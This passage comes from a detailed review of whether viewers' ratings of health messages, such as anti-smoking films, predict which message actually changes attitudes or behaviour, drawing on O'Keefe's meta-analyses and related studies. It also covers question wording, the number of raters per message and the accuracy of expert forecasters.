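This advantage shrinks as the number of candidates grows, because one person can rate many messages. Jankowski and colleagues had 286 respondents rate 24 messages, whereas an experiment with 50 people per message would have needed 1,200. Cappella's point about efficiency therefore applies most to shortening a long list and least to choosing between two finished films.

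#### Campaigns that worked

In the third reply, *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, Davis and Duke (2018) argue that the success of real campaigns is further evidence that ratings are useful for planning them.

A successful campaign shows the effect of the ads it broadcast, but not whether the rejected ads would have worked as well. Suppose an agency tests ten films, broadcasts the three with the highest ratings and sees more smokers try to quit. The other seven might have done just as well, since O'Keefe and Hoeken found that two competent versions of a message usually differ little in effect. A campaign that chose its films at random would often have succeeded too, if it had bought the same amount of airtime.

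An agency could test whether choosing films by rating helps by broadcasting its highest-rated films in some randomly chosen regions and its lowest-rated films in others. If smokers in the first group of regions made more attempts to quit, that would be direct evidence that it does. The test would be expensive, partly because the agency would have to pay to broadcast films that it expected to do worse. Without such a comparison, successful campaigns show only that pretested ads can work, which is consistent with O'Keefe's review.

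### O'Keefe's position

O'Keefe answered the commentaries in the same year. Since then he has argued that a pretest measure should be judged only by whether it identifies the more effective message, and that a study can't help to decide this unless it compares the effects of different messages. He has pointed out that some studies often cited in favour of ratings showed all of their participants the same materials. One such study, of a campaign to promote HIV testing, showed every participant the same three ads and a booklet. The researchers found that women who rated the materials higher had stronger intentions to get tested, and recommended that future campaigns use ratings to test their ads.

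O'Keefe is right on this point, and the confusion has continued since the exchange. Jongenelis and colleagues randomly assigned drinkers to one of three messages and found that those who gave higher ratings followed the advice more often over the next three weeks. They presented this as evidence that the scale can predict a message's effectiveness. But the result compares drinkers, so it doesn't show that higher-rated messages work better. Ranking the three messages by effect would have been difficult anyway, because each recommended a different habit: counting drinks, setting a limit in advance, or turning down a drink.

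O'Keefe, the main critic of ratings, also corrected himself. His 2018 review accepted that a strong correlation between ratings and outcomes across everyone who saw either of two messages would be a sign that ratings could be used to choose between the messages. He later called that reasoning wrong.

O'Keefe goes too far, however, when he concludes that ratings generally cannot predict which message will be more effective. His review found no significant difference from chance, but it had little power to detect a modest one. If ratings truly matched effects in 58 per cent of pairs, a review of 151 independent pairs would find a significant difference from chance only about half the time. An 80 per cent chance of finding one would require about 300 independent pairs, twice as many as he had, and his were not independent.

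### What 58 per cent rules out

The data are good enough to show that ratings are not a dependable way to choose between messages. Even the widest interval, which treats each of the 35 studies as a single comparison, has an upper limit of 74 per cent, so at best the higher-rated message would have the larger measured effect in about three pairs out of four. The upper limit of the naive interval is nearer two in three. A campaign planner would therefore be wrong to treat a higher average rating as settling which message will change more minds.

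The match rate of 58 per cent is compatible with worthless ratings, since every version of the interval reaches down to about 50 per cent or below. It is also compatible with moderately useful ratings, because with noisy effects, ratings that pick the truly better message 65 per cent of the time, and possibly more often, could produce it. The two main sources of error are noise in the measured effects, which makes ratings look worse than they are, and taking both measures from the same people, which makes them look better. Nobody can tell from the overall percentage which error is larger.

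The chance that the higher-rated message has the larger effect also depends on how far apart the ratings are, which a single match rate doesn't show. If ρ is 0.25, that chance is about 60 per cent when the gap in ratings is one standard deviation of the gaps usually found between messages, and about 70 per cent when the gap is twice that size. When the ratings are nearly equal, the chance is barely above 50 per cent. An agency can therefore put somewhat more trust in ratings that are far apart.

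Viewers rated the British informational film only 0.13 points above the testimonial. Suppose that the gaps between candidate films usually have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. With a ρ of 0.25, the informational film would be more effective about 54 times in 100. With a ρ of 0.45, the more generous figure that allows for noise, it would be more effective about 59 times in 100. If the agency had only the ratings, it should still broadcast the informational film, but it shouldn't expect much benefit from that choice.

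## How can ratings predict people's change but not messages' effects?

Ratings correlate with attitudes at 0.41 across people, but the higher-rated of two messages has the larger effect only about 58 per cent of the time. O'Keefe, whose review produced the 58 per cent figure, has argued since 2019 that the two findings don't conflict, because people's ratings can correlate strongly with their attitudes whether the ratings rank messages correctly, at random or backwards.

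### A data set in which ratings rank messages backwards

O'Keefe made his case with invented scores for twelve people, four for each of three messages. In each pair of numbers below, the first is a person's rating of the message and the second is their outcome, such as their attitude score after seeing it.

| Message | Rating and outcome for each viewer | Mean rating | Mean outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
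| A | (52, 48), (62, 58), (72, 68), (82, 78) | 67 | 63 |
| B | (50, 50), (60, 60), (70, 70), (80, 80) | 65 | 65 |
| C | (48, 52), (58, 62), (68, 72), (78, 82) | 63 | 67 |

Across the twelve people, ratings and outcomes correlate at 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. But message A has the highest average rating and the lowest average outcome, while message C has the lowest rating and the highest outcome. An agency that chose the message with the highest rating would have broadcast the least effective of the three.

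Every viewer of A has an outcome four points below their rating. For viewers of B the two are equal, and for viewers of C the outcome is four points above the rating. So among viewers of the same message, the one with the higher rating always has the higher outcome. These viewers differ by as much as 30 points, while the messages' averages differ by at most four, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between viewers of the same message.

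The covariance measures how much ratings and outcomes vary together. For each person, we multiply how far their rating is above or below the overall average rating by how far their outcome is above or below the overall average outcome. The covariance is the average of these twelve products, 122.3. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation. Ratings and outcomes both have a variance of 127.7, so that product is also 127.7, and the correlation is 122.3/127.7, or 0.96.

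A person's distance from the overall average has two components: the distance from the average for their own message, and the distance from that message's average to the overall one. The covariance therefore splits in two as well:

total covariance = average covariance within messages + covariance of the message means

For each message, the four ratings are 15 below, 5 below, 5 above and 15 above the message's average rating, and the matching outcomes differ from its average outcome by the same amounts. Multiplying each rating's difference by its outcome's difference gives 225, 25, 25 and 225, which average 125.0. The messages' average ratings are 2 above, equal to and 2 below the overall average rating, while their average outcomes are 2 below, equal to and 2 above the overall average outcome. The products of these differences are −4, 0 and −4, which average −2.7. The total is 125.0 − 2.7,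 or 122.3.

Now suppose the messages had ranked in the same order on outcomes as on ratings, with A at 67 and C at 63. The ratings would then rank the messages completely right instead of completely wrong. The second part would change from −2.7 to +2.7, but the correlation across people would rise only from 0.96 to 1.00.

### Why differences between people dominate

In real pretests, too, ratings vary much more among people judging the same message than between messages. In *The Development of an Instagram Reel-Based Bystander Intervention Message Among College Students*, students rated nine messages urging them to be active bystanders. The average ratings ran from 3.19 to 3.94 on a five-point scale, but the standard deviation among students was 1.33 for the lowest-rated message and 1.15 for the highest. If the nine averages were spread evenly over that range, differences between messages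 would make up about 4 per cent of the variance in ratings. For the two British anti-smoking films, which were 0.13 points apart, the figure is below 1 per cent.

Outcomes vary even less from message to message. When two versions differ by a *d* of 0.2, which is typical, the choice of version accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance in people's attitudes.

The split can be written for correlations too. Let *a* be the share of the variance in ratings that lies between messages and *b* the same share for outcomes. Then

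r(people) = r(within) × √((1 − a)(1 − b)) + r(messages) × √(ab)

where r(within) is the correlation among people who saw the same message and r(messages) is the correlation between the messages' averages. With *a* at 4 per cent and *b* at 1 per cent, the first multiplier is about 0.97 and the second is 0.02. If r(within) is 0.41, the correlation across people would be 0.42 when ratings rank the messages perfectly and 0.38 when they rank them exactly backwards. A study of 300 people can only measure a correlation of that size to within about 0.1 either way, so its result would look the same in both cases.

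O'Keefe's more abstract reason is that a correlation can't reveal an average, let alone the difference between two averages, because adding the same number to everyone's outcome leaves the correlation with ratings unchanged. But adding a number only to the scores of people who saw message A does change the correlation across all viewers, though usually by very little. If messages accounted for half the variance in both measures, and ratings ranked the messages in reverse order of their effects, ratings and outcomes could not be positively correlated across people. So the correlation across people and the correlation across messages are practically independent only when messages differ much less than people do. This is nearly always the case for campaigners choosing between competent films, so O'Keefe's conclusion holds for them.

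### The ecological fallacy in reverse

O'Keefe (2024), in *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses*, identifies the mistake about ratings as the atomistic fallacy, in which someone draws conclusions about groups from a correlation across individuals. Here the groups are the audiences of different messages. Social scientists have known about the reverse mistake, the ecological fallacy, since at least 1950. For example, a researcher who has only state averages might find that better-educated US states are richer and conclude that better-educated people earn more. That may be true, but a correlation across states can't establish it.

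He also distinguishes it from Simpson's paradox, in which a correlation among individuals reverses when the same individuals are divided into subgroups. That doesn't happen in the data set above, where the correlation is positive both among the viewers of each message and among all twelve people. It is negative only when the messages are the units of analysis.

This mistake is also common outside research on ratings. Researchers have found that people who are more absorbed in a story are more persuaded by it, and have advised campaigners to write more absorbing stories. But absorbed readers may differ from other readers in ways that writers can't control. O'Keefe cites work by J. Xu (2022) in which people who felt more shame also intended more strongly to donate to charity, but a comparison of shame appeals found no link between how much shame an appeal aroused and how strongly people intended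 to donate.

*Effects of Message Frames and Sources in TikTok Videos for Youth Vaping* may be an example of ratings missing a difference between messages' effects. Young people watched videos about quitting vaping, presented by either formal or informal experts. They rated the two kinds almost identically (3.05 and 3.03), but those who saw formal experts had stronger intentions to quit (6.16 against 5.64), after adjustment for how much they had wanted to quit beforehand. An agency relying on the ratings would have had little reason to prefer either kind. The evidence is thin, though, because the difference in intentions is only just significant (p = 0.04) and the standard errors allow a true gap in ratings of nearly 0.2 points in favour of the formal experts. In a larger study, the ratings might have favoured the formal experts' videos too.

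O'Keefe's argument shows that the two correlations can differ, not that they usually do, and he writes that whether they do is an empirical question. One could just as easily invent a data set with a correlation of 0.96 across people and a perfect ranking of messages. His stronger claim, that correlations across people are irrelevant to choosing messages, depends on ignoring what causes them. If judging a film convincing is a step towards changing one's mind, then a film that more people find convincing should change more minds, other things being equal. A correlation across people would be only weak evidence for that mechanism, and so indirectly for ratings, because other things could easily produce the same correlation.

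### Readiness to change

O'Keefe suggests that readiness to change could explain this. People who are already close to changing may rate messages higher, and then change more often, even if the messages do nothing. Zhao, Strasser and colleagues had discussed a similar idea in 2011. A smoker who has set a quit date is more likely to think that an anti-smoking film makes good points than a smoker with no wish to quit.

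Readiness to quit would explain why ratings predict change better across people than across messages. Random assignment spreads the smokers who are ready to quit roughly evenly among the films, so readiness adds to the covariance between ratings and change among people who see the same film, but almost nothing to the covariance between the films' averages.

Many studies have found that ratings depend on what people thought or did before they saw the message. Guillaumier and colleagues (2017) found that Australian welfare recipients who smoked rated various anti-smoking messages higher if they had more favourable thoughts about quitting. Thrasher and colleagues (2012) found that daily smokers in Mexico judged pictorial warnings less effective than occasional smokers did. In several other studies, smokers who gave higher ratings were more likely to have tried to quit before, to smoke fewer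 cigarettes or to plan to quit.

Psychologists sometimes divide people into stages of change, from not considering a new habit to having adopted it. In studies of ads against smoking (Donovan, Leivers and Hannaby, 1999) and drink-driving (Santa and Cochran, 2008), people at later stages generally rated the ads more favourably.

The pattern extends to other topics. In *Developing health and environmental warning messages about red meat*, people who had cut down on red meat over the past year rated the health warnings 0.57 points higher than people who hadn't, and the environmental warnings 0.68 points higher, after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics. These differences are several times the gap between the two British films. Chen, Grube and colleagues (2005) found that people who drank more frequently rated beer advertisements as more effective. Because beer ads encourage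 drinking, this result is hard to explain by frequent drinkers being more generous or more attentive raters in general. It fits the idea that people rate a message higher when they already lean towards what it recommends.

These findings show that ratings partly reflect where people started, but not how much of the link between ratings and later change comes from that. Ratings correlate with quitting at about 0.20 in the tobacco studies that followed people over time. If the films did nothing and readiness were the only connection, that correlation would equal the correlation between ratings and readiness multiplied by the correlation between readiness and quitting. If readiness correlates at 0.4 with quitting, for example, ratings would have to correlate at 0.5 with readiness to produce 0.20. That is possible, but high for two questionnaire measures. If the correlation were lower, something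 else would have to explain part of the 0.20.

Researchers can check this by measuring readiness first and adjusting for it. In *The association between viewing cigarette health warning labels and intention to quit*, Chinese smokers reported their intention to quit before and after seeing pictorial warnings. After adjustment for earlier intention, those who rated a warning better at making people think about quitting still intended to quit sooner. This seems to be evidence that readiness isn't the whole explanation. But smokers who rated a warning better at stopping people from giving cigarettes as gifts intended to quit later, and the researchers had to drop another rating question because it overlapped so much with the others. Such overlap makes the separate coefficients unreliable. A single question about intention also measures readiness imperfectly, so adjusting for it removes only part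 of readiness's influence.

The study that showed smokers ads from a pool of 100 is stronger evidence against the readiness account. The ads were assigned at random, so readiness can't explain why smokers who saw better-rated ads had stronger intentions to quit.

Readiness probably accounts for much of the correlation across people, and differences between messages probably produce a smaller link, of uncertain size, between ratings and effects. O'Keefe treats the readiness explanation as a hypothesis, and his point about the two correlations doesn't depend on it.

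### How to test both explanations

To separate the two, a study would need baseline measures, random assignment and many messages. Researchers would first ask smokers how much they want to quit and whether they have tried before. They would then show each smoker either a film chosen at random from a large set or an unrelated video, and ask those who saw a film to rate it. Weeks later, they would measure intentions and quit attempts. A separate sample from the same population would also rate the films, because a film that happened to be shown to more motivated smokers could get both higher ratings and better outcomes.

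Multilevel models are designed for data like these, in which viewers are grouped under messages. *Between messages and people* (2005) used one to study American adolescents' memory for health campaign advertisements, estimating the contributions of the ads and of the adolescents at the same time. For ratings, a suitable model would be

outcome = constant + W × (own rating − film's average rating) + M × (film's average rating) + B × (baseline readiness) + film effect + person effect

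The coefficient W describes how outcomes differ between people who rated the same film differently, and M describes how outcomes differ between films with different average ratings. An agency choosing a film needs M. If a researcher enters only each person's own rating, the model combines W and M in one coefficient, which mostly reflects W because people differ more than films. This is one reason why, as *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses* points out, a multilevel model doesn't in itself prevent the mistake.

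The control group, which saw the unrelated video, would allow a direct test of whether readiness explains the link between ratings and quitting. Researchers could use the film groups' baseline answers to work out which kinds of smoker rate the films highly, then find the same kinds of smoker in the control group. If the likely high raters in the control group quit more often than the likely low raters by as wide a margin as in the film groups, the films could not be the reason for the link. If the margin was clearly narrower, the films would be having more effect on the people who rate them highly.

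Such a study would need thousands of smokers. Suppose the true correlation between films' ratings and effects is 0.45 and the films differ by the usual small amounts. With 100 viewers per film, researchers would need about 56 films, or 5,600 smokers plus a control group, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the correlation. If the true correlation is 0.25, they would need about 186 films and 18,600 smokers. Measuring intention before the film as well as afterwards would reduce these numbers. If the two measures correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first removes about half the variance between people, so 50 viewers per film would give roughly the same precision as 100.

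## Do better questions or more expert judges improve the prediction?

Few campaigns could afford a trial with thousands of smokers, so researchers have tried to make ratings more accurate by changing the wording of the question, collecting more ratings for each message, and asking people who write messages for a living. Some wordings produce ratings that correlate better with the raters' own behaviour, but there is little evidence that any of these changes makes it much easier to tell which of two messages will change more minds. A checklist of persuasion principles has given better predictions, but only of which ads people remember.

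### What raters may be answering

In *On the Conceptual Ambiguity Surrounding Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2015), Yzer, LoRusso and Nagler argued that researchers had done very little work on what perceived effectiveness is, so the questions used to measure it varied from study to study. They also raise the possibility that viewers rate an anti-drug ad highly because they already think the drug is dangerous. Checking this would require data on how harmful the same viewers think each drug is, but Yzer, LoRusso and Nagler found none published alongside the ratings.

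The same could happen with films about smoking. If smokers fear lung cancer more than bad breath, a film about lung cancer could get higher ratings than one about bad breath, even if it told them nothing new. This is a worse problem for an agency than readiness to quit, because random assignment spreads the smokers who are ready to quit evenly across the films, while fear of cancer raises the ratings of only the lung cancer film, whoever watches it.

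Strong feelings may also raise ratings. Yzer, Vohs and colleagues (2011), in *Affective Antecedents of the Perceived Effectiveness of Antidrug Advertisements*, studied how 190 adolescents felt while watching anti-drug ads and how they rated the ads afterwards. Ratings of how convincing an ad was depended on how strongly the adolescents reacted (arousal), while ratings of how pleasant it was depended on whether the feeling was good or bad. So an ad can probably score well on "convincing" by being intense. Intense ads may also be more persuasive, but we can't tell from these ratings.

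Raters also differ in whose reactions they consider. Dillard and Ye (2008), in *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages*, asked 155 students and 100 community members to judge messages and report whose reactions they had considered. Most had considered more than one person or group, and their choice varied with both the message and the rater. Ratings were higher when raters considered more people or groups.

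This can change how messages rank because it doesn't add the same amount to every score. The people who come to mind depend on the message. A testimonial by a middle-aged man might remind viewers of their fathers and uncles, while a diagram of a lung reminds them only of themselves. The testimonial would then get a higher rating for a reason unrelated to its effect. Ratings also tend to rise when the question asks about people in general instead of the rater's own reaction, so an agency can't compare scores from questions that ask about different people.

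Some scales mix these questions. In the trial of physical-activity messages in *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance*, participants judged whether the material was convincing, whether inactive people of their own age would become more active after reading it, and whether it would help to convince friends and family. Each answer was scored from 0 to 3, and the three scores were added together. Someone who answers "no", "yes" and "definitely yes" gets 6 out of 9, as does someone who gives the same answers in the opposite order. Yet the first person is unconvinced, while the second is convinced but doubts that the material would help to convince friends and family.

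### Asking about the message or about its effect

Many researchers now recommend questions about effects perceptions, which ask raters what the message does to them. One reason, given by Baig, Noar and colleagues (2021) in *Incremental criterion validity of message perceptions and effects perceptions*, is that a question predicts a behaviour best when it is as specific as the behaviour. "This message is convincing" mentions neither smoking nor the smoker, while "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke" mentions both.

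The researchers tested the idea with 703 adult smokers from the San Francisco Bay Area, who brought their cigarettes to the trial office each week for three weeks. Staff put labels on the packs that warned one group about chemicals in smoke, such as formaldehyde, and asked the control group not to litter. At the last visit, the smokers rated the labels on six message questions and on the three effects questions of the UNC scale. They also reported their recent thoughts and behaviour.

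Baig and colleagues entered both ratings into the same model, so each coefficient measures, in standard deviations, how an outcome varies with one rating when the other is held constant. For effects perceptions, the coefficients ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 for negative feelings about the labels, thoughts about the chemicals, thoughts about the harms of smoking, and intentions to quit. They were lower for behaviour, at 0.36 for stubbing out a cigarette early, 0.53 for deciding not to smoke one, and 0.66 for trying to quit. Message perceptions better predicted how much attention smokers paid to the labels (0.82), but smokers with higher message perceptions were less likely to have tried to quit (−0.35).

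This comparison makes the two kinds of question look more different than they are. The two ratings correlated at 0.82, which leaves only about a third of the variance in each independent of the other (1 − 0.82² = 0.33). When a model has so little to separate two ratings, their coefficients can easily become large and take opposite signs. Adding back the shared part gives the simple correlation of each rating with trying to quit:

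effects perceptions: 0.66 + 0.82 × (−0.35) = 0.37

message perceptions: −0.35 + 0.82 × 0.66 = 0.19

So smokers who thought more highly of the labels were slightly more likely to have tried to quit. Baig and colleagues suspected that the negative coefficient might be a statistical anomaly. Effects perceptions are still more closely linked to quitting, but the gap between 0.37 and 0.19 is much smaller than the gap between 0.66 and −0.35.

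Some of the high coefficients probably come from asking nearly the same thing twice. The effects scale asks whether the message makes smokers concerned about the health effects of smoking, and one of the outcomes asks how much the labels made them think about health problems caused by smoking. The smokers also answered both at the same visit. Baig and colleagues recognised that this could inflate the links and used a stricter threshold for significance, but a stricter threshold only guards against chance findings.

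A more basic problem is that all these figures compare smokers rather than labels, so they can't show which label would lead to more quitting. For example, the littering label "Cigarette butts don't biodegrade" gives a smoker hardly any reason to quit. Yet when Baig and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, they found a similar pattern in each, although some links were no longer significant in the smaller samples. It seems that even among smokers who had seen only requests not to litter, those who agreed that the label discouraged them from smoking also reported more attempts to quit. The likelier explanation is that these smokers already wanted to stop, though a label about litter might put a few people off cigarettes.

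Baig and colleagues nevertheless conclude that messages without adequate effects perceptions will not change behaviour, so campaigns can use these ratings to decide which candidates to test further. This may be true, since a warning that discourages nobody is unlikely to make people quit. But they compared smokers, so their results can't support a claim about messages.

#### A trial with two sets of ads

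Rohde, Noar and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Message and Effects Perceptions for the Real Cost E-Cigarette Prevention Ads*, randomly assigned 557 young adults to watch ads from The Real Cost or information-only videos about e-cigarettes from the Mayo Clinic, an American medical centre. Effects perceptions were again the better predictor across people. When the model included both message and effects perceptions, only effects perceptions predicted beliefs about the risks of vaping (0.37) and intentions to vape (−0.26).

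The trial also compares two sets of messages, which is closer to what an agency needs. Viewers rated the campaign ads higher on message perceptions (3.82 against 3.29) and on effects perceptions (4.13 against 3.82). Those who saw the campaign ads also believed vaping was riskier (3.95 against 3.79), but their intentions to vape were no different (1.59 against 1.58). Both kinds of rating were therefore higher for the set that changed beliefs more, but neither indicated that intentions would be the same for both sets. With only two sets, the trial can't show which kind of question is better for choosing messages.

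The campaign ads scored 0.31 higher on effects perceptions. If the coefficient of −0.26 is in scale points and describes what happens when an ad raises someone's rating, that difference should have lowered intentions to vape by about 0.08. Intentions didn't fall at all. But a trial of 557 people could easily miss a difference that small, especially when hardly anyone intended to vape, so this is only a hint that the link across people doesn't hold across messages.

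Neither kind of question is consistently better at separating campaign ads from control videos. In the trial by Rohde and colleagues, message perceptions showed the wider gap, at least in raw points. In the vaping trial by Ma and colleagues, effects perceptions separated the ads from the control videos much more clearly. The size of the gap probably depends on what the control videos are like.

A reviewer could find out which type of question is better at choosing messages by repeating O'Keefe's count of matching pairs separately for each type. The original count, which combined ratings of all kinds, gave 58 per cent. Distinguishing a measure that is right for 65 per cent of pairs from one that is right for 58 per cent would take about 750 independent pairs for each measure, or somewhat fewer if every message had both kinds of rating. O'Keefe found only 151 pairs in total.

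### More ratings for each message

An average from a few raters is unreliable, because another few may rate the same message differently. Kim and Cappella (2019), in *An efficient message evaluation protocol*, analysed seven studies in which adult smokers rated anti-smoking messages. They suggest 25 ratings per message as a fair balance between accuracy and cost. They also found that a message's position in the sequence had little or no effect on its rating, so each smoker can rate several messages.

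Whether 25 is enough depends on how much the messages differ. Let *k* be the number of people who rate each message and *a* the share of the variance in ratings that lies between messages. The reliability of a message's average rating is then

reliability = k × a / (1 + (k − 1) × a)

Raters' individual quirks cancel out as *k* grows, while the differences between messages remain. The table uses an *a* of roughly 4 per cent, the figure from students' ratings of nine bystander messages. It also shows how often the higher-rated of two messages would be the more effective one if perfectly stable ratings correlated at 0.45 with messages' true effects.

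| Ratings per message | Reliability of the average rating | Higher-rated message is more effective |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 58% |
| 25 | 0.51 | 60% |
| 60 | 0.71 | 62% |
| 200 | 0.89 | 64% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 65% |

In a more varied set of messages, with *a* at 10 per cent, 25 ratings would give a reliability of 0.74. Reliability would also be somewhat higher if the same people rated several messages. But 25 ratings are too few to tell two similar films apart. The British informational film scored 0.13 points higher than the testimonial, but if 25 different people had rated each film, it would have scored higher only about 72 per cent of the time.

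People who compare AI systems often use even fewer raters. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* reports that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* reports that even five to ten responses per item are not enough for many common metrics.

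The last column of the table shows that a stable score isn't necessarily valid. Going from 25 ratings to an unlimited number raises the chance of choosing the more persuasive message only from 60 to 65 per cent. If the underlying correlation were 0.25, the chance would rise from 56 to 58 per cent. More ratings average out the disagreements between raters, but not the errors that raters share. If every smoker rates the lung-cancer film higher because lung cancer is frightening, asking another thousand smokers won't correct the error.

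In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors early in the COVID-19 pandemic*, participants in two pretests rated many short messages, and several scored significantly higher than a control message. The researchers then randomly assigned new participants to see one of four messages or none. All four messages increased people's intentions to follow public-health guidelines compared with no message, but across three experiments, none was consistently better than a standard public-health message. One that appealed to reciprocity seemed to beat it, but not when the researchers repeated the experiment about two weeks later. The pretests reliably identified messages that people thought more persuasive, but those messages worked about as well as the standard one.

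Kim and Cappella's protocol is still useful when there are dozens of candidate messages. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication Research and Practice* describes it as a quick way to rank a large set of messages that complements field tests of the long-term effects of a few. For that purpose, being right 60 per cent of the time is better than choosing at random.

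### Asking professionals

Political campaigns pay large sums for professional advice on messages, but professionals may not be good at predicting which messages persuade. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effects of political messages in survey experiments with 67,215 observations, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict those effects. Both groups did little better than guessing.

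This is stronger evidence about choosing messages than any of the studies of question wording provide, because the researchers compared predictions with the effects of different messages. Instead of rating a film, forecasters had to predict how a message would affect the public, which is what a campaign wants to know, and they still did badly. Errors in the measured effects would pull everyone's score towards chance, so some forecasters may have been more skilful than they appeared. But those errors affect practitioners and laypeople alike, so they give no reason to think that professional experience helps much.

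In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and behavioural-science practitioners predicted the effects of messages more accurately than laypeople did. The researchers asked 1,034 people from these three groups to predict how seven messages would affect Republicans' and Democrats' attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards masks, compared with a baseline message. The forecasts correlated with the measured effects, but all three groups expected larger effects than the messages had.

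Overestimating effects doesn't matter for choosing a message, since a forecaster who doubles every effect still ranks the messages correctly. But seven messages are very few for testing whether someone can rank them, and the messages had no detectable effect on Democrats, which left little to rank in half of the task. The experts may therefore have been more accurate partly because they expected smaller effects, which wouldn't make them better at choosing messages.

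Experts in advertising predicted little better than novices. In *Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles*, Armstrong, Du, Green and Graefe took 96 pairs of American print ads, each pair for the same product and brand, and asked people to predict which ad in a pair more readers had remembered the next day. People with some experience in advertising were right in 55 per cent of 2,764 judgments, and novices in 54 per cent of 10,809. The experts had expected to be right 85 per cent of the time.

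The term "expert" is used loosely here, however. Of the 144, 128 were online workers who claimed at least a year's experience in advertising. The other 16 worked at two American advertising agencies or in a Microsoft advertising department in China, and they were right in 60 per cent of their 320 predictions. Armstrong and colleagues thought their test might underestimate the best practitioners. They may be right, but 16 people are too few to show it.

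Pooling the judgments improved the predictions. When the researchers used each group's majority choice as its prediction, the experts were right for 64 per cent of pairs and the novices for 59 per cent. With 96 pairs, each figure could be off by about ten points either way, so the difference may be due to chance. About 110 novices judged each pair, yet the majority was wrong for about four pairs in ten, which is further evidence that adding more judges doesn't remove the errors they share.

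### A checklist of persuasion principles

Armstrong and colleagues also had judges rate how well ads followed principles of persuasion, instead of asking them for predictions. Armstrong had earlier drawn up 195 of these principles, most of them based on experiments. One is that an ad should identify the benefits of the product. Seventeen novices trained for about an hour and then rated how well ads followed each relevant principle. Before analysing the results, the researchers gave more weight to principles about strategy than to those about details such as punctuation, and to those with more evidence behind them. One rater's scores correctly predicted the better-remembered ad for 61 per cent of pairs, and the consensus of five raters did so for 75 per cent.

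Copy tests were right 57 per cent of the time on average, compared with 59 per cent for the pooled novices. In these tests, 369 people imagined that they were in the market for the product and reported how likely they were to look for more information, to consider the brand, and to buy it within a year. The three versions of the test scored 62, 51 and 58 per cent. In the version that scored 62 per cent, each person saw only one ad of a pair, as in a survey experiment.

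The checklist's lead, 75 per cent to 57, is large, and the checklist had scored much the same, 76 per cent, with the original raters, before a hard drive failed and the researchers lost nine raters' data. But Armstrong, who devised the checklist, also led the test of it. He and a colleague had already checked the principles one by one against ads from the same series of books, and had dropped a minor one partly as a result, so the test data were not entirely new. The researchers also chose only ads for practical products, because they expected the principles to work best for these.

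A bigger limitation is that the study measured recall rather than persuasion. The researchers cited an earlier correlation of 0.52 between recall and intentions to buy, and estimated from it that the better-recalled ad would also make more people want to buy in about 76 per cent of pairs. If the checklist's mistakes about recall were unrelated to intentions to buy, it would pick the ad that made more people want to buy in about 63 per cent of pairs (0.745 × 0.76 + 0.255 × 0.24). The sign formula converts the same correlation into agreement on 67 per cent of pairs, which would lower the checklist's score to about 59 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because many of the checklist's principles come from experiments on persuasion rather than memory.

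Using recall as the outcome also puts copy tests at a disadvantage in this comparison, because they measured intentions to buy. Even a copy test that always identified the ad that made more people want to buy would have picked the better-recalled ad in only 67 to 76 per cent of pairs. So the 57 per cent is weak evidence of how well copy tests predict buying.

An agency could try the checklist on its two anti-smoking films, although the principles have not had a comparable test on health messages. Raters needed about 45 minutes for each pair of ads, so five raters with an hour's training each would spend nearly nine hours on one pair. An experiment in which 100 smokers each spent five minutes watching one film and answering questions would take about the same total time, and it would measure what the smokers thought about smoking instead of what they remembered.

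## Is measured attitude change a better guide to what people do?

The agency wants smokers to stop, so an experiment that measures their attitudes or intentions also relies on a proxy. The agency needs to know how often the film that changes attitudes most also changes behaviour most.

O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) examined this question using 317 studies that compared two versions of a message. The studies covered 22 kinds of contrast, such as stressing what people gain by acting versus what they lose by not acting. Where a study measured more than one kind of outcome, O'Keefe checked whether the same version did better on both. According to Tappin and Hewitt's *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* (2024), the version that did better on attitudes also did better on behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons (82 per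 cent), and the version that did better on intentions also did better on behaviour in 102 of 109 (94 per cent).

The sign formula that turned the 58 per cent match rate for ratings into a correlation of about 0.25 works here too. Solved for the correlation, it is

ρ = sin(π × (P − 1/2))

This gives 0.84 for attitudes and 0.98 for intentions. Tappin and Hewitt concluded from simulations that the correlations must be at least 0.85. If the comparisons were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.6 to 0.95 for attitudes and from 0.92 to almost 1 for intentions. Both intervals lie entirely above the naive interval for ratings, which ends at 0.48.

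### Whether the same people gave both answers

O'Keefe compared effects within studies, and persuasion experiments usually measure attitudes and behaviour in the same participants. This makes the two outcomes more likely to agree, because chance differences between the groups who see each version can favour the same version on both. The same thing can happen when one sample provides both the persuasiveness ratings and the measured effects.

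Let R be the reliability of the measured differences between messages, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same for attitudes and behaviour. When the same people supply both,

r(measured) = R × r(true) + (1 − R) × r(people)

where r(true) is the correlation between messages' true effects on the two outcomes and r(people) is the correlation among people who saw the same message. When separate groups supply the two outcomes, the second term disappears. Take small experiments with an R of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.7 and a correlation among people of 0.5. The measured correlation is then 0.56 with one group and 0.21 with two, so the better version on attitudes would also be the better one on behaviour in 69 per cent of pairs in the first case and 57 per cent in the second. The same quite good measure would look much better than ratings or no better, depending only on who answered the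 questions.

This makes it unfair to compare 82 per cent directly with 58 per cent, because some of the studies in O'Keefe's review of ratings measured the ratings and the effects in separate samples.

Shared luck can't explain the whole result, though. The formula is a weighted average, so the measured correlation must lie between the true correlation and the one among people. If attitudes and behaviour correlate at 0.5 among people, a measured 0.84 implies a true correlation at least that high, allowing for the error in a sample of only 60. Luck alone would produce 0.84 only if attitudes and behaviour correlated that strongly among people, and few attitude scales come close to that in predicting later behaviour. The figure for intentions is harder to judge. If a study measures "behaviour" by self-report a few minutes after asking about intentions, the two questions may measure almost the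 same thing.

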